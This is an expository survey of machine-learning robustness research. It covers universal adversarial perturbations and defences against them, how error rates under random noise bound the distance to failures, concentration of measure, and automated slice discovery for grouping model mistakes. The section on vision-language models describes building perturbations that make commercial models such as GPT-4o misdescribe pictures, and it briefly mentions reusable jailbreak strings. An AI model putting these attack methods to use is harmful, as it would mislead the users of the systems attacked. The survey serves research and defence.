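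The team then drew a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 directions and scaled it to a length of 2,000. This vector fooled CaffeNet on 38% of new photographs. Random vectors of the same length from the full space fooled it on 10%, and the algorithm's pattern fooled it on 85%.

The smaller space helps because a random vector of length $L$ in $d$ dimensions extends only about $L/\sqrt{d}$ in any particular direction. To cross a flat boundary at distance $D$, it must be about $D\sqrt{d}$ long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this length at roughly 20,000 for most photographs. With about 150,000 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 390, so $D$ is about 50. In a 100-dimensional space that contains the boundary's normal, a vector of length 2,000 typically extends $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along the normal, four times as far as necessary. Half of such vectors point away from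 the boundary and a few of the others fall short, so we should expect success on about 40% of photographs, close to the measured 38%. The match is partly luck, since photographs differ in their distance from the boundary.

### Boundaries that curve around the images

Flat boundaries can't easily explain fooling rates of 85% or more. When a linear classifier sorts images into two equally common classes, a perturbation that pushes one class towards the boundary pushes the other away, so it can change at most half of the labels. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the boundary curves around the images in certain directions that many images share.

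Take an image at distance 1 from the boundary, and suppose that in some flat slice through the image the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ with the image inside. The image is then $R-1$ from the centre. If it moves at right angles to the normal, Pythagoras's theorem says that it meets the circle after a distance of

$$\sqrt{R^2 - (R-1)^2} = \sqrt{2R-1}.$$

For $R = 50$ this is about 10 in either direction. If the boundary were flat, the image would never reach it. A single perturbation can therefore fool a classifier on images whose normals point in unrelated directions, as long as their boundaries all curve inwards along that perturbation.

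The 2017 paper proves a general version. Suppose that near almost every image, the boundary has curvature of at least $\kappa$ in most directions of some $m$-dimensional subspace. Then a universal perturbation exists with length roughly $1/(\kappa\sqrt{m}) + 1/\sqrt{\kappa}$, in units of the distance to the boundary.

To test this, the team measured the curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 images for LeNet, a small convolutional network, and found the directions of greatest average curvature. Random vectors from the space of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images and were a fifth as long as ordinary random noise has to be to do the same. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but required at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of normals did worse. These results are good evidence for the curvature account, at least in a small network.

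The boundary is still nearly flat in most directions, so this result is compatible with the broad, almost flat boundaries that other researchers measured around single images. Curvature alone also does not make a classifier easier to fool. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that a classifier's vulnerability to attack on an image depends on the image's distance from the boundary, and a curved boundary need not be closer than a flat one.

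### The perturbation as a feature

A competing explanation is that a universal perturbation works because the network recognises something in it. The 2016 experiments already contained a hint of this. When the perturbation changed GoogLeNet's labels, images from many different classes received the same few labels.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested the idea using the scores that a network computes for every class before it picks a label. They recorded VGG-19's scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together. With a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion", the combined scores correlated strongly with the perturbation's scores and hardly at all with the image's. They concluded that the perturbation contains the dominant features, while the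 image acts like noise. By contrast, the scores for perturbations made for a single image were only weakly related to the combined scores, so these perturbations seem to work only together with their image.

If the image is only noise, an attacker shouldn't need the classifier's training photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore built perturbations from COCO, a separate collection. According to their survey, these fooled VGG-16 on 92% of images, compared with 94% for perturbations built from ImageNet. For ResNet-152, the figures were 80% and 90%.

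Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found further support in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. When magnified, universal perturbations showed shapes like birds' heads and the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective on their own. Universal perturbations still had some effect when shifted sideways, whereas image-specific ones dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

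The two accounts may describe the same directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found the most curved directions for each class and moved images along them. One such direction was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding it to almost any image, such as a picture of a deer, made a CIFAR-10 network classify the image as a frog. The network also used this direction to recognise real frogs. Jetley and colleagues concluded that a network can't ignore such directions without losing some accuracy.

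### Repairing the weakness

In the 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to repair VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each training image with probability one half. When they ran their algorithm again on the retrained network, the fooling rate had fallen from 93.7% to 76.2%. It was 80.0% after a second round with ten new perturbations, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

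The curvature account offers a reason why training on ten patterns did not remove the common cause of the failures. Just changing the order of the photographs makes the algorithm produce a different pattern, nearly perpendicular to the last. Ten patterns cover only a few directions of the shared subspace, and an attacker can still use the rest.

Later methods keep producing new perturbations while the network trains. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) split each batch of training images into groups of up to 64 and computed a fresh perturbation for each group. They measured how large a universal perturbation was needed to make the network misclassify 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, the required change per pixel value rose from 14.9 to 44.1 (out of 255), while accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 93% to 90%. On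 200 ImageNet classes, the required change rose from 8.4 to 25.6, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Perturbations of this size are clearly visible.

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the training by keeping one perturbation throughout and updating it each time they updated the network. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 91.8% of images correctly under a newly computed universal perturbation that changed each pixel value by at most 8, compared with 9.2% for an ordinary network.

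Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, noticed that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. In one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell for every class except "bird". They therefore trained with a separate perturbation for each class. On CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8, this raised accuracy under a universal attack from 20.2% to 94.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.2% to 94.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy under attack from 5.4% to 74.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.9% to 77.1%. Jetley and colleagues were right to expect some loss of ordinary accuracy, but the loss is modest for small images and small perturbations.

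### Vision-language models

Universal perturbations still work on much newer systems than the classifiers of 2016. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built perturbations against CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, changing each pixel value by at most 12. They used up to 64 versions of CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers. At each step, they favoured the encoders that the perturbation was fooling least. A single perturbation worked on other encoders and datasets, and on vision-language models that wrote captions or answered questions about pictures. Perturbations built with more encoders transferred better. Many vision-language models contain a CLIP encoder, which helps explain why they share the weakness.

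In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a harder goal, which was to make a commercial model describe any picture as though it showed a chosen target, such as a cat. They could not see inside the commercial models, so they built the perturbation on public encoders, with a limit of 16. On pictures not used to build it, its success rate was higher than that of the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Google's Gemini 2.0. Both companies have since released stronger models.

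Other work extends the approach to more kinds of input. *LAMP* (2026) develops universal perturbations for tasks that involve several images, and *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines an image perturbation with a fixed replacement word in the text. Attackers have also found reusable strings of text that jailbreak chat models.

### How many of the failures lie in the shared direction

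A universal perturbation shows that the failure regions of most images extend in a common direction. But it produces only one failure per image, and each image has a great many others.

Most images can be misclassified with a much smaller change than the universal perturbation. By the arithmetic above, CaffeNet's nearest boundary is typically about 50 away from an image, so a universal perturbation of length 2,000 is about 40 times as long as the smallest one that would work. Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that on ImageNet, a change of 2 per pixel value is often enough for an attack designed for one image, while universal attacks usually use 10.

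Image-specific attacks also exploit much more of what a network has learned than universal ones do. Park and colleagues perturbed images from ten classes, each towards a randomly chosen class, and relabelled them as those classes. They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal ones. With image-specific perturbations, the new network was right 74.5% of the time, so the perturbations must have contained a lot of information about the classes. With universal perturbations, it was right 23.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

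The clearest evidence comes from testing repaired networks with a different attack. Shafahi and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps for each image separately. All the attacks in the table could change each pixel value by at most 8.

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy under image-specific attack |
|---|---|---|
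| Ordinary | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| On universal perturbations | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| On image-specific perturbations | 86.1% | 45.8% |

A variant of the universal training, which updated the perturbation by a different rule, did almost as well against universal attacks (91.6%) but scored only 2.6% against image-specific ones. So training can remove nearly all the universal failures of a given size while almost every image can still be misclassified with a perturbation chosen for it. But a network that resists all image-specific attacks of a given size must also resist all universal ones of that size, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also choose the same one every time.

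The failures that remain after a repair may also have less in common. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that image-specific perturbations of MNIST digits shared a direction in an undefended network but not in adversarially trained ones. Mummadi and colleagues suggest one reason why image-specific and universal attacks need different repairs. An attacker who knows the image can weaken features already in it, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add misleading patterns. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because such features appear in different places in different photographs.

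## How random noise errors predict the nearest failure

Image classifiers also fail on photographs with added random noise, which looks like the grain in a picture taken in poor light. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that these failures and adversarial examples are signs of the same problem. If we know how often a classifier fails on noisy copies of a photograph, we can predict roughly how far the photograph is from its nearest failure.

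### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph correctly, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies of the photograph that it gets wrong. Each copy has a separate random number added to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $d$ be the distance from the photograph to the decision boundary. Suppose also that the boundary near the photograph is flat and that everything beyond it is a failure. The failure region is then a half-space, which has one flat side and no other limits.

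Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a weighted sum of the random numbers, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it also has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. A noisy copy fails if this part is larger than $d$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below $t$. Then

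$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. Its value is negative when $\mu$ is below one half, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

In Ford and colleagues' example, 1% of noisy copies fail at $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, the boundary is 2.33$\sigma$, or 0.23, away. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. The nearest failure is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, so the nearest failure would be further away than a typical noisy copy. A 1% error rate in noise can therefore explain a failure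 only 0.23 away without a strangely shaped boundary.

By this formula, developers would have to reduce the error rate in the same noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000 just to move the boundary twice as far away, to a distance of 0.47.

### Why a single lump is the best arrangement

Real failure regions need not be half-spaces, but a theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, limits how far away the nearest failure can be for a given error rate, whatever the region's shape. It resembles an older result that, of all plots of land with a given area, a circle needs the least fence. The Gaussian version replaces the area with the probability that a noisy copy is a failure, and the length of the fence with the probability that a noisy copy lies just outside the failure set. For a given probability of failure, a half-space makes this second probability as small as possible.

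For any classifier with error rate $\mu$ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest failure is therefore at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the distance in the formula above. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of a failure, whatever the classifier. The median distance reaches this upper limit when the failures fill one side of a flat boundary.

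Scattering the failures reduces this distance surprisingly little. If ten half-spaces in perpendicular directions share the 1% equally, the median distance falls from 0.23 to 0.16, and with a thousand half-spaces it is still 0.11. Failures scattered across many tiny regions could be much closer, but clustering can't keep them far away.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original photograph. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 photograph and wrong about everything beyond. About 1% of the noisy copies would then fail, and a typical noisy copy would be only about 0.16 from a failure, but the photograph would be 5.71 from one. Splitting the failures among ten half-spaces instead of one also moves them farther from the photograph, to 0.31, because each half-space then contains fewer noisy copies. So if a network's failures are near the predicted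 distance from both the photograph and its noisy copies, they are probably arranged more like one half-space than like many.

### Measurements on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested five image classifiers. Three were trained on CIFAR-10, one normally, one with noisy images and one with adversarial examples. The other two were trained on ImageNet, one normally and one with noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest failure. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts.

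They also made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest failure to each copy. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the theoretical maximum. The true distances may be shorter, because the search can miss the nearest failure.

To look at the regions directly, the team drew two-dimensional slices through image space. Each slice passed through a photograph, a failure found with random noise and a failure found by an attack. In a CIFAR-10 example, both failures lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, where the network saw a frog. At $\sigma = 0.04$, 0.21% of noisy copies landed in the frog region, for which the formula gives a distance of 0.115. The attack found a frog at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.)

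For another test image, about 1.7% of noisy copies failed at $\sigma = 0.05$. The formula puts the boundary 0.106 away, and the closest failure the team found was 0.12 away. They then averaged many of the noise failures. If those failures had been scattered in all directions, the average would have been close to the original photograph, and the network should have classified it correctly. If the failures instead filled a half-space, the average of any set of them would also be a failure. The network misclassified the average, although with only 55% confidence. This is good evidence that the failures around this image lie mostly on one side.

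In one of the other slices, however, two noise failures lay beside a boundary that did not come near the photograph. In another, the noise failure and the attack failure received different wrong labels. For a photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ as miniature poodles. The attack found an image classified as a poodle at a distance of 0.189, compared with a predicted 0.246. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found one classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A flat boundary that close would make 38% of the noisy copies fail. Unless that many do fail, the indri region must be much narrower than a half-space.

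A slice also shows only two dimensions out of thousands, so regions that look separate in it may be connected outside it. The slices are therefore better evidence that two failures are connected than that they are separate.

### What training changes

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the line. Its nearest failures were further from the photographs than its error rate in noise predicted, so adversarial training did more than move a flat boundary back. It also made the network fail less often in noise. The theorem implies that once a network is near the limit, failures can move further from the noisy copies only if they also become rarer.

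Measuring the error rate in random noise gives developers a way to check a repair without running an attack. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences already known to work only by hiding the gradient from attackers. None reduced the error rate in noise.

The check can also fail. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy in noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise instead corrupted a fifth of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which protects it from small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was also right on only 55% of images with severely altered contrast, while the ordinary one was right on 86%. A repair that makes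 failures more distant under one measure can therefore create more failures nearby under another.

Training on noise does not eliminate noise errors. At $\sigma = 0.15$, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy images classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Why mild noise seldom finds the failures

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that adding random noise to images is a poor way to find the vulnerable ones, even if noise and attacks lead to the same regions. They trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and measured the smallest successful attack they could find on each image. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations per image, up to a chosen multiple of that size. For a typical pair, perturbations up to twice the size of the attack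 caused at least one failure on 0.17% of the vulnerable test images. The figure rose to 2.6% for perturbations up to five times the size and 41% for those up to ten times. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, perturbations up to ten times the size caused a failure on 2.5% of vulnerable images.

This agrees with Ford and colleagues' result, because on CIFAR-10 the noise has to be about 24 times as long as the distance to the nearest failure before 1% of noisy copies fail. If the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the distance to it would cross it about once in 66 million draws, so 2,000 draws would almost never produce a failure. Sutton and colleagues saw more failures than that. Their attack may have missed closer failures on many images, or the boundaries may curve towards the images.

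### Two spheres

Researchers can compare a network with the theoretical limit most exactly on artificial data. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, 2018) trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found failures at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on it. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

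The limit comes from the round cap described earlier. The average distance from a random point to the cap is roughly $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\mu$ is now the share of the sphere that the cap covers. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to a failure was close to this limit.

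The network with no observed mistakes fits the limit less well. If its failures formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, they would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, and the 10 million test points on the inner sphere should have included around 300 failures. They included none, so the failures must have been less compact than a cap.

Failures on this task are also avoidable. A simpler network, which takes a weighted sum of its squared inputs, learned a perfect boundary with unlimited data. With a million training points, it got 325 of the 500 weights wrong but made no mistakes in 20 million random tests. The errors from the wrong weights largely cancel out at a random point, but an attacker can cause a mistake by moving the point towards an axis whose weight is wrong.

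### Whether real images force failures to be close

The theorem about spheres relies on concentration of measure. A distribution is concentrated if every region that contains a modest share of it, such as 1%, is close to almost all of it. Any classifier that makes mistakes on a concentrated distribution must be vulnerable to small perturbations. Noisy copies of a photograph are concentrated by construction, but a collection of real photographs might not be.

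Gilmer and colleagues found that the error rate limits the distance to the nearest failure much less tightly for MNIST digits than for points on a sphere. Digits vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A half-space along the direction of greatest variation contained 1% of the images and was 6.59 away from an image on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had its nearest failures at an average distance of only 1.3. Like the cap on the sphere, a half-space along a direction of little variation was small but close to most images. It contained 0.01% of them and was 0.084 away on average.

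Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general test in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They searched for a region that contains a given share of a dataset's images and has as few other images as possible within reach of an attack. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, they covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces instead in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. On artificial Gaussian data, where the theoretical optimum is 84.13%, their method found 84.18%.

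The table compares the regions found on CIFAR-10 with the failures of a real, adversarially trained network. Attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

| Failure set | Share of images inside | Share inside or within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, similar error rate | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, lower error rate | 5.9% | 18.1% |
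| Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |

A classifier could thus be wrong on about 5% of CIFAR-10 images while attacks of this size put only about 1% more at risk. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration was not the only reason real networks are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues went further and ruled it out as an important factor for the datasets they tested. On MNIST, a trained network had seemed close to the limit in the earlier search, with 10.7% of images at risk against an estimated minimum of 8.3%. The half-space search, which allowed a similar error rate, found a region with only 1.75% of images inside it or within reach of it.

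These regions belong to hypothetical classifiers, and no one has shown that training could produce them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that it probably would not, because the search ignores what the images show. In their example, two classes form overlapping clouds of points, and the search puts all the mistakes at the far edge of one cloud, where the correct label is obvious. Real classifiers make mistakes where the classes are hard to tell apart. Using several people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, they confirmed that trained networks tend to fail on images whose labels people disagree about. When they required the hypothetical failures to fall on similarly ambiguous images, the estimated limit on robustness became much lower, though the best networks still fell short of it.

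### Later conclusions

All of these limits assume a classifier that already makes ordinary mistakes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) studies a limit that applies even to a classifier that makes none. If an attacker can turn pictures from two classes into the same image, no classifier can label both correctly. How often this happens depends only on how far apart the classes are.

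People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so the classes in ordinary photographs are presumably far enough apart that a small change doesn't turn one into another. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) show that if a classifier resists perturbations of length $\epsilon$ on nearly all inputs, at least one class must have nearly all of its inputs inside a volume that shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-n\epsilon}$ as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. They call this concentration too, but they mean that the data are packed into a tiny part of the space. If every class is packed like this and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though their proof doesn't provide a general way to find one.

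Networks may have nearby failures for reasons unrelated to the data. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that in very wide, untrained networks with random weights, the smallest successful perturbation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the input. This is the same scaling as on the sphere.

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the number of dimensions that each of a network's classes spreads over. In a simplified model where a class is an ellipsoid, each dimension the ellipsoid doesn't extend into adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. Training can change how many dimensions a class spreads over, whereas developers can't change the number of pixels or how photographs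 vary.

Across the 18 networks, the fewer dimensions a network's classes spread over, the further those classes were from random images, as predicted. In the most robust networks, some images sampled from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs and deer, whereas samples from ordinary networks looked like noise. But none of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce the number of dimensions, so the comparison does not show whether reducing it would make a network robust or whether adversarial training causes both the lower number of dimensions and the robustness.

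## Grouping a model's ordinary mistakes

Most mistakes a model makes in everyday use involve neither an attacker nor added noise. If a hospital's X-ray classifier is wrong about 5% of patients, its developers need to know whether those patients have anything in common. Researchers look for subgroups, called slices, that they can describe and on which the model does poorly. This search is called slice discovery. Measuring the distance between pixel values is little help, because two X-rays of the same condition can differ in almost every pixel.

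Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described classifiers that often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains often appear in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and the classifiers had learned to rely on them. These failures share a cause, and developers can collect more X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains once someone notices the pattern. Someone has to notice it first because hospital records may not note which X-rays show a drain.

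### How Domino finds a slice

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates this search in three steps. It first turns every input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using a network trained on inputs paired with text. For photographs this network is CLIP, which gives a picture an embedding similar to those of sentences that describe it, so pictures with similar content also have similar embeddings.

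Domino then divides the inputs into clusters, using the classifier's errors as well as the embeddings. It treats the data as a mixture of overlapping clouds, each with its own typical location, true label and prediction. For an input with embedding $z$, true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat y$, it calculates

$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

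where $S_j$ is the $j$-th cloud, and it adjusts the clouds to make the product of these values over all inputs as large as possible. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the content of the pictures matters. A larger $\gamma$ favours clouds whose members share a true label and a prediction, such as collapsed lungs that the classifier labelled healthy.

Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, so that the description doesn't just name that class, such as "collapsed lung". It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference.

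No one has a full list of the slices on which a real model does badly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted some. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case they either made a subgroup rare in the training data, made a feature correlate with the label, as the chest drain does, or gave a subgroup many wrong labels. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's exact name or a synonym for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabelled ones.

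Domino did much better with CLIP's embeddings than with the failing classifier's own activations. With CLIP, the share of a cluster's ten most typical photographs that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 percentage points higher. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices, presumably because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it. But for correlated slices in photographs, sorting the inputs by true label and predicted label, a much simpler method, worked better than Domino's clustering. A developer trying to find a problem like the chest drain might do just as well by looking through all the collapsed lungs that the classifier missed.

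The 36% measures how often Domino finds a slice that is known to exist, not the share of an ordinary model's mistakes that belong to any slice.

### Testing the groups on people

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such clusters lead people to true conclusions about a model with no planted errors. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They then produced 60 groups of photographs: 20 using Domino, 20 using a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and 20 by randomly sampling photographs in which the network had missed the object.

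Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. They saw 20 photographs from each group and described the kind of photograph the network seemed to handle badly, such as broccoli on pizza. Three different students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

For each description, Johnson and colleagues then gathered a new sample of matching photographs, whether or not the network had failed on them. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on the sample was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general. They found at least 15 matching photographs, enough for a rough check, for 136 of the descriptions.

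Of these 136 descriptions, 51% were correct. That included 73% of those for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random samples. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant. So Domino helps, but more than a quarter of the descriptions of its groups were wrong.

Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a group looked more uniform. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups. The students also often disagreed. For 75% of these groups, at least one of the three wrote a different description from the others, and for 30% all three differed.

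### Why a convincing group can be misleading

Suppose a network misses 5% of trains in any weather, and so misses about 50 of the 1,000 trains in snow in a set of test photographs. An algorithm that looks for groups of similar photographs with many errors can put 40 of those 50 into one group and leave out nearly all the trains in snow that the network found. Anyone looking at the group would blame the snow, even though the network misses trains just as often in other weather.

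Because the algorithms look for groups with a high error rate, a cluster may contain only the examples the model gets wrong from a category it mostly handles well. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the wrong descriptions. A developer who responded to such a cluster by collecting thousands of photographs of trains in snow would be trying to fix a problem that does not exist.

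To avoid this mistake, developers need to find every input that matches the description, including those the model handled correctly, and calculate the error rate on all of them. This is hard when no one has labelled the data. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that seems to mistake harmless comments about Muslims for toxic ones. A search for the words "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The researchers' tool, SemSlicer, turns a description into a question for a language model, which decides whether each text in the dataset matches. The researchers also examined 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing evaluations and found that developers almost always defined groups by existing labels or simple properties such as text length.

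### Grouping mistakes by their cause

Other researchers have tried to improve the clusters by grouping mistakes that have the same cause. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, look for the cause in the training data. They use influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if developers retrained the model without one training example. They treat two mistakes as having the same cause if the same training examples contributed to both.

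On Domino's planted slices, this method did better than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. For rare slices in photographs, 65% of the top ten images belonged to the planted slice, compared with 40% for Domino. On another benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but it also had a higher false discovery rate (15% versus 7%).

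The method can also trace a mistake to the training examples that caused it. Wang and colleagues trained a network to estimate age from bone X-rays, after adding an artificial mark, such as a stripe, to every training X-ray from one age group. The network then failed on unmarked X-rays from that group. The method found these failures, and about 80% of the training examples it identified as their cause carried the mark.

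However, it has the same weakness as Domino. In a simplified case that uses only the network's last layer, Wang and colleagues show that the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)\cdot(y'-p') \times (x\cdot x').$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the activations of the two examples, $y$ and $y'$ are their true labels, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the network gives each class. The first factor compares the errors. With two classes, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 on both examples, the first factor is 1.8. If it gives the correct class 0.05 on one example and 0.99 on the other, the factor is 0.019. So among photographs of trains in snow with nearly the same activations, two that the network misclassifies count as about 95 times as similar as one that it misclassifies and one that it classifies correctly.

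This helps explain a result on news articles. A language model that sorted articles into four topics made 475 mistakes on 7,600 test articles, and nine clusters with a combined accuracy of 3% contained about 440 of them. In one cluster, the model labelled all 45 business articles as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names in the text misled it. Testing that explanation would require the model's accuracy on all business articles that name a country. With four topics, there are only 12 ways to confuse one topic with another, so the nine clusters may be little more than a list of the common confusions.

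*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of mistakes inside concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name, such as a bird's size, and then choose a label from those predictions alone. It finds the features that most affect the label on misclassified examples, clusters the mistakes by the model's predictions of those features, and describes each cluster by the features that define it. On four datasets with known weak groups, it generally recovered the groups better than earlier methods. In one version of a task that separates land birds from water birds, 83% of the top ten images belonged to the known groups, compared with 62% for Domino.

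CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, so its clusters can't show how often the model is right about similar inputs. In the bird task, for example, one known weak group is land birds photographed against water, but Konforti and colleagues report that the model classifies about 80% of these correctly. They trace some of the failures to a narrower group, land birds that the model takes to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, and the share is close to 100% for medium-sized birds beside a lake. This imbalance is a plausible cause of those failures, but confirming it would still require measuring the error rate on all land birds that the model takes to be medium-sized.

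### Contrasting failures with nearby successes

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to language models. It generates new test questions through two kinds of search. One moves to topics that earlier questions have not covered, and the other makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a name. A language model writes the questions and uses web searches and code to check the correct answers.

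ProbeLLM then clusters the failures, using an embedding of each question together with a description of the error. To describe each cluster, it gives a language model a few typical failures and several from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If a model fails on one physics problem but solves a nearly identical one, "physics problems" is too broad a description. These pairs address the flaw that Johnson and colleagues found, but a handful of them can't replace an error rate for the whole category.

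ProbeLLM's clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, left between 32% and 51% of the failures unclustered for the five models with published figures. HDBSCAN forms clusters where points are dense and treats the rest as noise. The unclustered failures may be isolated mistakes, or they may belong to families of which the search found too few examples.

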